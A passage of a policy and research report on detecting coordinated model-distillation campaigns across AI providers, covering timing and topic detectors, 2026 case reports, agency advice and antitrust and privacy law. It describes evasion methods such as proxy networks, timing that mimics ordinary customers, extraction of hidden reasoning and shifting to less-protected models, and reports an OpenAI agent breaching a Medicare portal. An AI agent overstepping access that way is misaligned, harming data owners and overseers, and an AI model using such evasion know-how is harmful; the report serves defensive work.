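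The two accounts in the earlier coin example were always active together, whereas these accounts take turns. Khilar measures this with the ratio

R = (variance of the number of busy accounts) / (sum of the accounts' own variances)

Suppose two accounts are each busy half of the time. Each has a variance of 0.25. If they are independent, the variance of the total is 0.5, so R is 1. If exactly one is busy at any moment, the total never changes and R is 0. Neither account looks unusual alone. More generally, if a program has workers that are each busy a share p of the time, and spreads their requests at random over M accounts, then

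R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

For workers that are busy 80% of the time and share 40 accounts, R is about 0.20. Other dispatchers leave different patterns. For example, one that goes through a list of accounts in order makes neighbouring accounts busy at overlapping times.

Khilar tested the method on records from Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models. The data covered three separate hours, each with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. Khilar used one hour for development and finalized the detectors before opening the other two. The records have no labels for campaigns, so Khilar added 11 simulated groups of accounts to each hour.

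Ten of Khilar's 16 predictions for the two held-out hours were correct, counting each hour separately. The detectors gave 10 of the 11 simulated groups the expected label and flagged at most 4% of random groups of real accounts. Given 20% of a group's accounts, they ranked the rest above unrelated accounts with an AUROC of at least 0.94 within 20 minutes. That ranking result covers only four of the simulated groups, and in earlier tests, accounts run by some other kinds of dispatcher were much harder to trace.

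A search without any known accounts failed to find the simulated group in either hour. Khilar's formula had predicted that such searches would be faster. A corrected formula accounts for two of the ten successes, but this was an easy test because the formula mostly predicted that the search would find nothing within the hour.

In the development hour, the search found a group of 46 real accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests. If a program had chosen accounts at random, the counts would have varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 14. The near-equal counts are strong evidence that one program was using the accounts in rotation. Khilar found a similar group of 56 accounts in a held-out hour, but only by repeating the search on the busier accounts after the planned test had missed it. The records don't show who ran either group, and both may be legitimate.

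Timing links accounts that run the same software, including accounts that belong to one honest company. In Khilar's live tests, a simulated company that spread its work over ten accounts was at least as easy to link as a campaign. If there are ten such companies for every campaign, only one in 11 groups that a search finds will be a campaign. Some campaigns escaped because their timing matched that of independent customers, and Khilar proves that no timing test can reliably detect these. In a simulation with tight limits on requests per account and on the number of workers, escaping reduced the attacker's speed by 39% to 45%. With looser limits, it reduced the speed by almost nothing.

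### A simulated provider with unreliable labels

Companies rarely publish records of confirmed misuse, so *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) simulated an entire AI provider. The simulated attackers ran coordinated campaigns and could adapt when the provider restricted their accounts. Distillation campaigns used 12 accounts on average, and these accounts behaved like ordinary users at first.

Lee trained a detector to score each session, using labels like those a real security team would have. Some labels were wrong, many attacks had no label, and other attacks were labelled late. Lee then tested the same detector against three sets of labels. One measure was AUPRC, which summarises precision across all catch rates. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about the share of anomalies, here between 0.7% and 3.2%.

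| Labels used in the test | AUPRC | Catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| True answers from the simulation | 0.993 | 99.3% |
| Verdicts confirmed by investigators | 0.609 | 80.1% |
| The security team's everyday labels | 0.313 | 37.9% |

The detector seems much worse when tested against everyday labels, because they mark many attackers as harmless and some harmless users as attackers. When it flags an attacker whom the team missed, that counts as a false alarm. A federation that used its members' everyday labels to choose between detectors could reject the better one.

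The near-perfect score on true answers is probably far too optimistic. The simulation gives attackers recognisable habits, such as sharing devices and registering accounts in bursts, and the detector then finds these habits. Lee acknowledges that this may be circular. The test may also have been too easy because Lee split the training and test data by account and assumed that this separated the campaigns too. A campaign has several accounts, so unless Lee assigned whole campaigns to one side, the detector could have trained on some of a campaign's accounts and been tested on others.

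The detector judges individual sessions, and Lee leaves identifying whole campaigns to later work. But the detector does use evidence from other accounts. Shared network addresses, shared devices and the rate of new registrations were among its most important clues, after the volume of requests and the range of topics.

### When different companies hold the accounts

None of these studies divided a campaign among real companies. In the closest test, Khilar split accounts into small groups with one campaign account in each, and every detector failed in all 352 trials.

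Khilar's formulas also show how the evidence weakens when each company sees fewer of the accounts. Take a campaign with 40 accounts whose requests, taken together, are 26 times as concentrated by topic as unrelated requests. If the campaign divides its requests among the accounts at random, a company that holds k of them sees a concentration of about 1 + 25k/40. For timing, a company that holds a share f of the accounts sees

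R = (1 − pf) / (1 − p/M)

if the dispatcher chooses among all 40 at random. With workers busy 80% of the time, this gives the following values.

| Campaign accounts at each company | Topic concentration (unrelated accounts: 1) | Turn-taking ratio R (unrelated accounts: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 40, at one company | 26 | 0.20 |
| 20, at two companies | 13.5 | 0.61 |
| 10, at four companies | 7.3 | 0.82 |
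| 1, at 40 companies | 1.6 | 1.00 |

Companies could recover the lost evidence without exchanging prompts, but the different signals require different kinds of sharing.

If two companies use the same list of capabilities and mark conversations in the same way, combining their **inventories** with OR gives exactly the result that Magnet would get from pooled records. A user with two of four capabilities at each company could turn out to have all four. But the companies must know that both accounts belong to the same person, because combining the inventories of unrelated users would soon make almost everyone look dangerous. Private matching of payment cards could provide this link in some cases. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which proposes a detector that searches past conversations for requests with the same hidden goal, also warns that identities split across providers would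 leave gaps in coverage.

Detecting **shared infrastructure** also requires matching across companies. If 12 accounts use the same device and three companies hold four each, each company sees only its own four. Comparing device codes privately would let the companies count all 12.

Topic similarity can help link accounts across companies. Companies with the same encoder and settings could each compute a list of numbers describing each account's topics, and a server could compare the lists as if all the accounts were in one place. But the lists would reveal something about every customer's interests, and pooling would make the campaign's accounts a smaller share of the total, a condition under which Khilar's detectors failed. It would be more practical for a company that has already identified some campaign accounts to share only those accounts' lists, so that others can look for similar accounts.

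Timing can also connect accounts that have no identifier in common. To test a suspected group, each company could report how many of its accounts in the group were busy each second, along with the sum of their variances. Adding these figures gives the same R as pooling the records. The companies would need closely synchronised clocks, and they would still have to decide which accounts to test. Searching through all accounts requires much more data and takes longer as their number grows. Khilar's search found the 46-account group with 20 minutes of data when searching 891 busy accounts, but needed an hour when searching all 3,014.

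**Small shifts in topic** are easier to detect when companies combine their counts, if they know which accounts to watch. Suppose the campaign of 19,680 requests is divided equally among four companies. Working alone, each company could miss about 26 extra requests on the useful topic, or 103 across all four. If they added up their counts, the total they could miss would fall back to 51. They would only need to exchange the number of requests from the linked accounts and how many of those were on that topic.

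Sharing can help even when a campaign looks ordinary at each company. Suppose groups of honest users who resemble the campaign appear at each of four companies in half of all weeks, independently of one another. A company working alone with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch its part of the campaign at most 2% of the time. These lookalikes appear at all four companies in only one week in 16, so a joint detector with the same false-alarm rate can catch the campaign up to 16% of the time. In practice the gain could be much smaller, because a homework deadline or a new benchmark can bring similar groups of honest users to all four companies in the same week.

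## Case reports: copying campaigns and agent incidents in 2026

The studies of coordinated accounts mostly relied on simulated campaigns. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described real ones, in which Chinese AI developers allegedly used thousands of accounts to collect training data from American models. Their reports include some of the clues that led investigators to the accounts and, in a few cases, how long the investigation took. They also include evidence held by one company that another could have used.

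### Tracing accounts to a developer

Anthropic published the first of these reports, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. These came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account.

Anthropic's investigators used several of the clues that research detectors use. The accounts they attribute to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used hundreds of accounts of different types. In both cases, request metadata pointed to particular people at the companies. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, which a detector trained only on usage patterns would miss.

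Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic gives no start dates for the three campaigns, so outsiders can't work out how long each ran before anyone noticed.

In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms and supported Anthropic's conclusions about who was responsible. Anthropic does not name the partners or the cases, and it does not credit the partners with finding any of the campaigns.

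The developers reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access in places where Anthropic does not offer it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. These networks also split requests between Anthropic's own service and cloud hosts. Since a host such as Amazon does not share customers' prompts with Anthropic, Anthropic's figures may omit some of this traffic.

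### Customers who thought they were using another model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Alibaba's was the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Moonshot's campaign shows more about the limits of detection, because many of the requests came from Moonshot's own customers.

Customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi models, but Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 56 per account, or fewer than six a day.

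Khilar's results suggest that requests alone may not reveal such a campaign, but Anthropic found this one. Anthropic looks for irregular account data to identify proxy networks, then tries to attribute a whole network to one organisation before acting. Its success suggests that the useful evidence was in how the accounts were set up and connected, although nobody knows how many similar networks it missed.

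Developers can't simply pool their logs to catch such campaigns, because passing the relayed requests to other developers would expose customers' sensitive data again. Some requests contained live passwords, and one customer submitted surveillance footage of a targeted person. The customers had not chosen to send anything to Anthropic. Sharing payment details or network addresses in protected form would reveal much less.

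Even those clues can be misleading, because one proxy network may serve several actors. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Separately, Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, and its operator logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts also used. A matching network address may therefore identify a common supplier without showing that its customers know each other.

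### Four weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign against the company's own models. The operators wanted the models' hidden reasoning, which a model produces before its final answer. This reasoning is valuable for training because it contains steps that the answer leaves out.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that activity began at a low volume on 1 July and surged on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July, no more than four days after the surge began but almost four weeks after the earliest activity that OpenAI has identified.

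OpenAI then found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. Searching for accounts similar to known examples also worked well in Khilar's experiments. But similar prompts do not prove that one actor controlled all the accounts. OpenAI could not determine whether the operators were a single group, and attributed only a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot.

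Independent researchers tested related weaknesses in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and reported their findings to the companies. Some of the earliest suspicious requests at OpenAI could therefore have come from this research, though no public evidence shows that they did.

OpenAI worked with outside providers to stop the campaign by disrupting accounts whose activity passed through the providers' services. It shared its findings with governments and through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It plans to give models hosted by partners the same protections as its own products. The public report appeared 64 days after the campaign ended, although OpenAI may have warned other developers sooner.

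The published counts allow a rough comparison of how hard each campaign worked its accounts.

| Campaign | Period | Accounts or users | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Over 3,500 | About 850 exchanges |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | About 280 exchanges |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 requests |
| Moonshot's relay to Claude | 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 requests |
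| Surge at OpenAI | 2 days | Over 4,000 | About 2 matching requests |

An alarm set at 100 requests a day would catch a typical account in the first two campaigns but not in the other three. The comparison is approximate, because averages don't show the busiest accounts and OpenAI counted only requests that matched the pattern. The Zhipu figure also assumes that all 770,609 exchanges in one part of its campaign came through the 273 accounts.

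### What the American agencies told companies to look for

The joint advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI, dated 8 September, describes operators who sent requests to developers directly, through cloud hosts, and through resellers that hide details about their users. If a company blocked one route, the operators' software automatically switched to another. A developer that saw traffic stop could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had stopped the operators.

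The agencies list several warning signs:

- more use than a subscription would normally support;
- new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage;
- volumes typical of a large company.

These fit one practice described in the advisory, in which teams of developers share premium subscriptions. They would be much less useful against Moonshot's relay, where a typical account sent six requests a day. For campaigns with so few requests per account, the more relevant advice is to correlate activity across developers, hosts and resellers.

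The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This makes a false alarm more harmful than blocking the account would, because an honest customer can complain about a block but may never find out why their answers got slightly worse.

### Who was behind the accounts?

Establishing that accounts are working together is easier than identifying who directs them. Outsiders can't check the technical data that led Anthropic to particular employees, because Anthropic has not published it. For the network of fake dating apps in its September report, Anthropic listed web domains and a network address that other companies could search for. It published no such list for the distillation campaigns.

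Anthropic and OpenAI each implicated Moonshot using their own logs, and the American agencies also named it, which provides some corroboration. But the companies share information with each other and with the government, so these are not three independent findings.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model through distillation. Zhipu did not immediately reply to questions about Anthropic's October report, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

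Moonshot's denial concerns what it used for training, which a developer can't confirm or rule out from its logs. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days before the surge at OpenAI, so answers collected during the surge could not have gone into that release. Only the low-volume activity earlier in July could have contributed, if Moonshot was responsible for it. The timing doesn't rule out earlier collection, and the agencies believe that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

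The advisory's dates are a clearer problem. It states that DeepSeek collected outputs between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have given the wrong end date or combined several campaigns. Either way, the advisory's account of which data trained which model can't be treated as exact.

Reporters have raised other doubts. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many of the users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's February accusations within a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. That debate is about whether the conduct was wrong, so it does not affect the evidence that the accounts were coordinated.

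The two companies making the accusations also have reasons to publicise campaigns by Chinese rivals, though this doesn't make their findings false. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Both companies pressed the US government to act against distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). They were also preparing to sell shares to the public when they released their autumn reports, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*.

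Some campaigns may collect data without generating suspicious requests. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The conversations took place in other companies' applications, which logged and sold them, so the requests Anthropic received could have been ordinary. SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed the data, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchase.

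### Agents in other organisations' systems

When an agent breaks into a computer system, the victim has records that the AI company lacks. The September report describes attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. They stole keys that gave companies access to AI models, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

During those three weeks, the attacks would have appeared in Anthropic's logs under an innocent customer's name. The customer could have noticed unexpected charges, and the new victims could have seen strange log-ins. Combining the three observations might have exposed the stolen key sooner, but parties that did not know about each other would have had to make contact.

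Some of these attacks moved too fast for slow information sharing to help the victim. One intruder went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Only a rapid alert could help to stop such an attack, though a shared detector that the parties retrain every week might learn from it afterwards.

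Shared fingerprints of malicious files can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer flagged it. This supports AWS's advice to look first for unusual behaviour inside a network.

In June, one of OpenAI's own agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

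The agent's operator and the victim each held part of the evidence. The company running an agent can record its instructions and commands. The owner of a portal can record which data a visitor opened, when, and from what network address, but may not be able to tell that the visitor was an AI agent or who ran it. Both sets of records cover the same requests, so matching their times and addresses could connect them quickly.

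The Medicare breach was therefore a split by facts, and the facts were fairly easy to link. A jointly trained detector might have helped recognise the agent's behaviour as abnormal, but once OpenAI knew, a message to the portal's owner would have been enough. The dates alone do not show how much of the delay was in noticing the breach and how much in reporting it.

### Did one company's tip lead to another's detection?

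No AI developer appears to have published a case in which its own monitoring missed an actor until another developer sent a tip. Such cases may well exist, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists "intelligence partners" among its sources on suspicious activity. Several public cases are similar to the kind described here.

The dating-app case in Anthropic's September report is the clearest example of an operation split between AI providers. An app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April. The studio used another company's small model to suggest replies for paid human workers, and an image model to make profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the deception.

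Anthropic sent its findings to the other AI companies and worked with them to disrupt the studio's use of their models. The findings were clearly useful to those companies, but Anthropic does not say whether they had already noticed the studio or what each of them did in response. The case therefore does not quite document a tip leading to a detection.

Zhipu's staff also used a leading model from a second American developer to solve cybersecurity problems, and had Claude grade the answers. Anthropic could therefore see signs in its own logs that the other developer's model was being misused. Anthropic does not say in its report whether it warned that developer.

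Zhipu first tried Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of its safeguards. Anthropic saw Zhipu's staff move to an older Claude model and the other developer's model because they thought these had weaker protection. One company's defences can therefore push an actor towards another company's models, which is a strong reason to warn other companies when a campaign suddenly stops.

In an earlier case, in 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. Here one company spotted misuse of another's model, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's main cloud provider and a major investor. Competing developers may be less willing or able to help each other.

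The independent researchers who tested hidden reasoning in July had a more visible effect. After the three developers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. But they had reported a weakness rather than an actor, and a weakness is easier to share because the recipient can test it without customer records or links between accounts.

### Successes without a count of misses

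The autumn reports contain impressive figures on prevention, but they cannot show how much misuse remains because companies can count only the campaigns they detect. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described the leading companies' efforts against misuse as a "mixed success". These companies have to balance stricter controls against easy access for honest customers.

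According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. If that estimate counts only collection Anthropic can recognise, the true fall could be smaller. Suppose distillers used to collect 100 units, of which Anthropic could recognise 90. If they now collect 30 and Anthropic can recognise only 5, the recognised amount has fallen by 94% but the total by 70%.

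Anthropic also gives a false-alarm rate of less than 0.1% for the new safeguards. If that rate applies to single requests, it allows up to 1,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. The company has a commercial reason to keep errors low. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reported that it acknowledged turning away significant revenue.

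OpenAI published a follow-up, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, in November. In its tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and updated safeguards. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The tests measure whether an attack works, not how well OpenAI can find the accounts behind it.

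OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The pace rose considerably over the summer. More campaigns, better detection or quicker replacement of banned accounts could each explain the rise. Alibaba, for example, quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic's first accusation against Alibaba covered activity from 22 April to 5 June (Uren, 2026), but Anthropic's later total covers activity into July, so the campaign had apparently continued or resumed.

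Comparing different parties' findings can reveal campaigns that one of them may have missed. The American agencies say that StepFun, another Chinese developer, collected data from several Claude models between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic did not name StepFun in its February or September report. It may have missed the campaign, lacked enough evidence to name the company, or decided not to publish the finding.

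Companies could also use such comparisons to estimate how much they both miss. Ecologists do this with animal populations, using a method called capture–recapture. If two developers flag n₁ and n₂ of the payment cards that distillers use at both companies, and m cards are on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose company A flags 400 cards and company B flags 300, with 60 in common. A has found 60 of B's 300, or 20%, so its 400 cards are probably about 20% of the total, which would be 2,000. Together the companies have flagged 640 different cards, which leaves about 1,360 that both missed. They could find the overlap through private matching.

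The estimate assumes that a card's chance of being on A's list does not depend on whether B flagged it. If both companies catch the same careless operators, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small. The public lists of accused developers probably have this problem. Anthropic has named seven and the agencies six, with five in common, which gives an estimated total of 8.4. Together they have named eight, so by this estimate almost none are missing. But the agencies may have relied partly on Anthropic's evidence. Both lists also contain only Chinese companies, so the estimate is of little use for developers elsewhere.

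## The record of existing exchanges between companies and governments

Rival AI developers already exchange some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, that covers three kinds of information:

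- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, such as suspected attackers and technical traces of their activity;
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum seems to pass documents and datasets between specialists. Its published descriptions mention no automated feed of signals or shared detector. According to its February 2026 *Progress Update*, members have shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which supported their efforts to make their models safer. The update doesn't give the number of reports exchanged, accounts closed or attacks stopped, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the exchange has made.

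In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), written for a House subcommittee in June, the Forum's director recommended that such channels focus on meaningful signals instead of volume. That makes sense when people have to read every report, but the clues that link a spread-out campaign can be thousands of small facts, such as when each account was active, that nobody would report individually.

Membership is another limit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run cloud services, so the Forum could in principle combine a host's records with a developer's. However, none of its six members is a specialist reseller or a small business that runs agents. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that SpaceXAI and startups are also missing. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading developers.

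By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs of distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed it took part. People familiar with the effort said it remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Meserole told Congress in June that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Even so, OpenAI later sent the Forum its findings on the July campaign.

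### What antitrust law allows

Under American antitrust law, agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers are almost automatically illegal. Courts judge most other cooperation by weighing how much it harms competition against how much it helps. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because such bidding led to unsafe buildings.

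Sharing technical warnings is much less risky. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement covers technical information such as attack signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs, output, customers or business plans.

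Information about distillation can be both technical and commercially sensitive. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, suggests sharing account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. These resemble the technical clues in the 2014 statement, but each suspicious account belongs to a customer, and figures for many accounts could reveal a company's sales.

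Antitrust officials doubt that AI companies need an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from new competitors. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

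The article in Just Security counters that official guidance does not stop private companies or states from suing, and that asking the agencies for an opinion often takes months. Late in 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The article is not neutral, because the people who wrote it developed an early version of a bill to change the law. Not all developers seem equally worried. OpenAI's policy chief said in September that it needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

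The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill that members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would let companies share information about certain AI risks. These include weapons, loss of control over AI, and distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security. To rely on the bill's exemption, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose.

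That condition could be hard to meet for distillation, the case companies care about most. Stopping a distillation campaign may protect national security, but it also protects the developer's revenue. American officials have estimated that distillation costs developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to the Hindustan Times. A rival or a banned customer could argue in court that protecting revenue was a substantial part of the motive.

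The exemption for sharing information also excludes boycotts and exchanges of price or cost data. Companies could tell each other about a suspicious account, but they might not be protected if they agreed not to serve its owner, so each would have to make that decision separately. The network of fake dating apps described in Anthropic's September report used several companies' models and would probably fall outside the listed risks. Existing law may allow companies to share warnings about such a scam, but the bill would give them no extra certainty.

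The sponsors' summary, Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), mentions notifying the Justice Department before any coordinated action. But the bill requires notice only for agreements to delay or limit AI, so companies could exchange information about users without telling the government. Bloomberg reported in September that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defence bill. The Senate had not begun to debate the defence bill by early November.

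### What privacy law allows

The bill would change only antitrust law, so companies would still have to follow privacy law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a network address or a hashed email counts as personal data if the company holding it can reasonably link it to a person. Sharing it requires a legal basis, most likely "legitimate interests". This basis applies if the sharing is necessary for a genuine purpose and the person's rights do not outweigh that purpose. The regulation names fraud prevention and network security as legitimate purposes.

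A company could make a good case for sharing the card codes of 50 accounts that its investigators have tied to a campaign. The search for linked accounts in the coin example required minute-by-minute activity for every customer, which a company would struggle to justify sharing because nearly all of them would be innocent. Hashing would not remove the problem, because another company could still match the codes to its own customers.

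In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when certain online services can disclose the content of users' communications. It gives them more freedom to disclose other records, such as account details, to another company than to the government. It is unclear how the Act applies to chatbot conversations.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides broader protection. It lets companies share technical signs of cyberattacks, shields them from many lawsuits, and requires them to remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. But Congress wrote it for conventional cyberattacks, and an article in Just Security argues that it does not cover the newer risks from AI. It would probably help more with sharing an intruder's network address than with sharing a distiller's prompts.

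Even this protection expires on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, although the House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists on adding a provision about speech to any long-term renewal.

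The table is a rough guide to how these rules would apply.

| What a developer might share | Antitrust risk | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak with personal details removed | Low | Low |
| Card codes and network addresses of suspicious accounts | Low for a short list, higher for a whole customer list | Moderate; needs a legal basis |
| Numbers and times of requests | Higher if they reveal total sales | Low for totals, moderate for single accounts |
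| Full prompts and answers | Depends on the business secrets in them | High |
| A promise that every member will ban an account | High | High, especially if software decides alone |

### Centres that governments have proposed or built

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, collects threat reports from companies in one industry and passes them on to the others. The Trump administration proposed one for AI in July 2025. In February 2026, an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called its progress an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government does not appear to have opened it since. A private association launched a separate body called AI-ISAC in October 2025.

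Supporters want a centre where companies and governments share information with each other. In *AI Integrity* (2026), Banerjee and Aarne recommend one that would let developers and national security agencies warn each other about attempts to tamper with models. Sceptics mostly object to creating a new centre. IT-ISAC, itself an existing information-sharing centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using the centres that already exist. Meserole also believes that building on trusted relationships would be faster. CISA already has a voluntary process, published in January 2025, for sharing information about AI cybersecurity.

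A fusion centre would go further by combining companies' findings with secret intelligence. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues that governments have information about hostile groups that could help developers recognise misuse, but keep it classified. Cyberattacks are common enough for companies to learn from experience, but attempts to make biological weapons are rare, and Hersman writes that governments and developers have no established channel for sharing information about them.

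This is a good argument for splitting detection according to the facts each party holds. A developer might see an ordinary question about growing a virus, while an intelligence agency knows that the person asking belongs to a violent group. Neither party's records need show an anomaly on their own. But combining the two facts might require the agency to reveal whom it is watching, or the developer to let the agency search its users' conversations.

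The only new government system in operation, Gold Eagle, deals with software flaws rather than anomalies in AI systems. The White House launched it in July 2026 to coordinate the discovery and repair of these flaws, many of which AI models now find. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the system takes in reports of flaws, validates them and removes duplicates. Participation is voluntary.

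Companies can report a software flaw without sharing customer records, as with the hidden-reasoning weakness that researchers reported in July. Gold Eagle could give intruders fewer ways into a company's network, but it would not reveal when the same intruder has accounts at two AI developers. Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government had overstated what Gold Eagle would achieve, though it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

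### Results from older exchanges

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, publishes more about its results than the Frontier Model Forum does. Its Lantern programme, launched in 2023, deals with cases where one abuser's activity is split across companies. An abuser may meet a child in a game, move to a messaging app and sell images on a third service. Companies in the programme share signals such as usernames, email addresses and image fingerprints. The coalition warns that a signal is only a clue, so each company investigates before it acts.

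During Lantern's pilot, the file-storage company Mega shared links that it had removed for containing child abuse material. Meta used them to start an investigation, and removed more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts from Facebook and Instagram. Meta might eventually have found some of these without help, but Mega's tip clearly led to Meta's action. AI developers have yet to publish a case of this kind.

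Members added roughly 300,000 signals in 2024, bringing the total to over one million. The coalition credited the programme with action against more than 100,000 accounts that year. The number of accounts divided by the number of signals is not a success rate, because a signal can lead to many accounts or to none. The totals also don't show how many people the companies suspended by mistake, or how many appealed successfully.

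The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database of fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, which it has reported covers more than 300,000 distinct items. Members compare new uploads with the database and decide for themselves what to remove. Matching finds copies well, but a video has the same fingerprint whether a recruiter or a human-rights investigator posts it. An investigator whose video is removed can appeal to the platform, but may not know that another company supplied the fingerprint.

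AI misuse would create more such cases. Most companies agree on what counts as child abuse material, and it is illegal almost everywhere. But a request to scan a network for weaknesses could come from an intruder or a security tester, and even someone who read the whole conversation might not know which.

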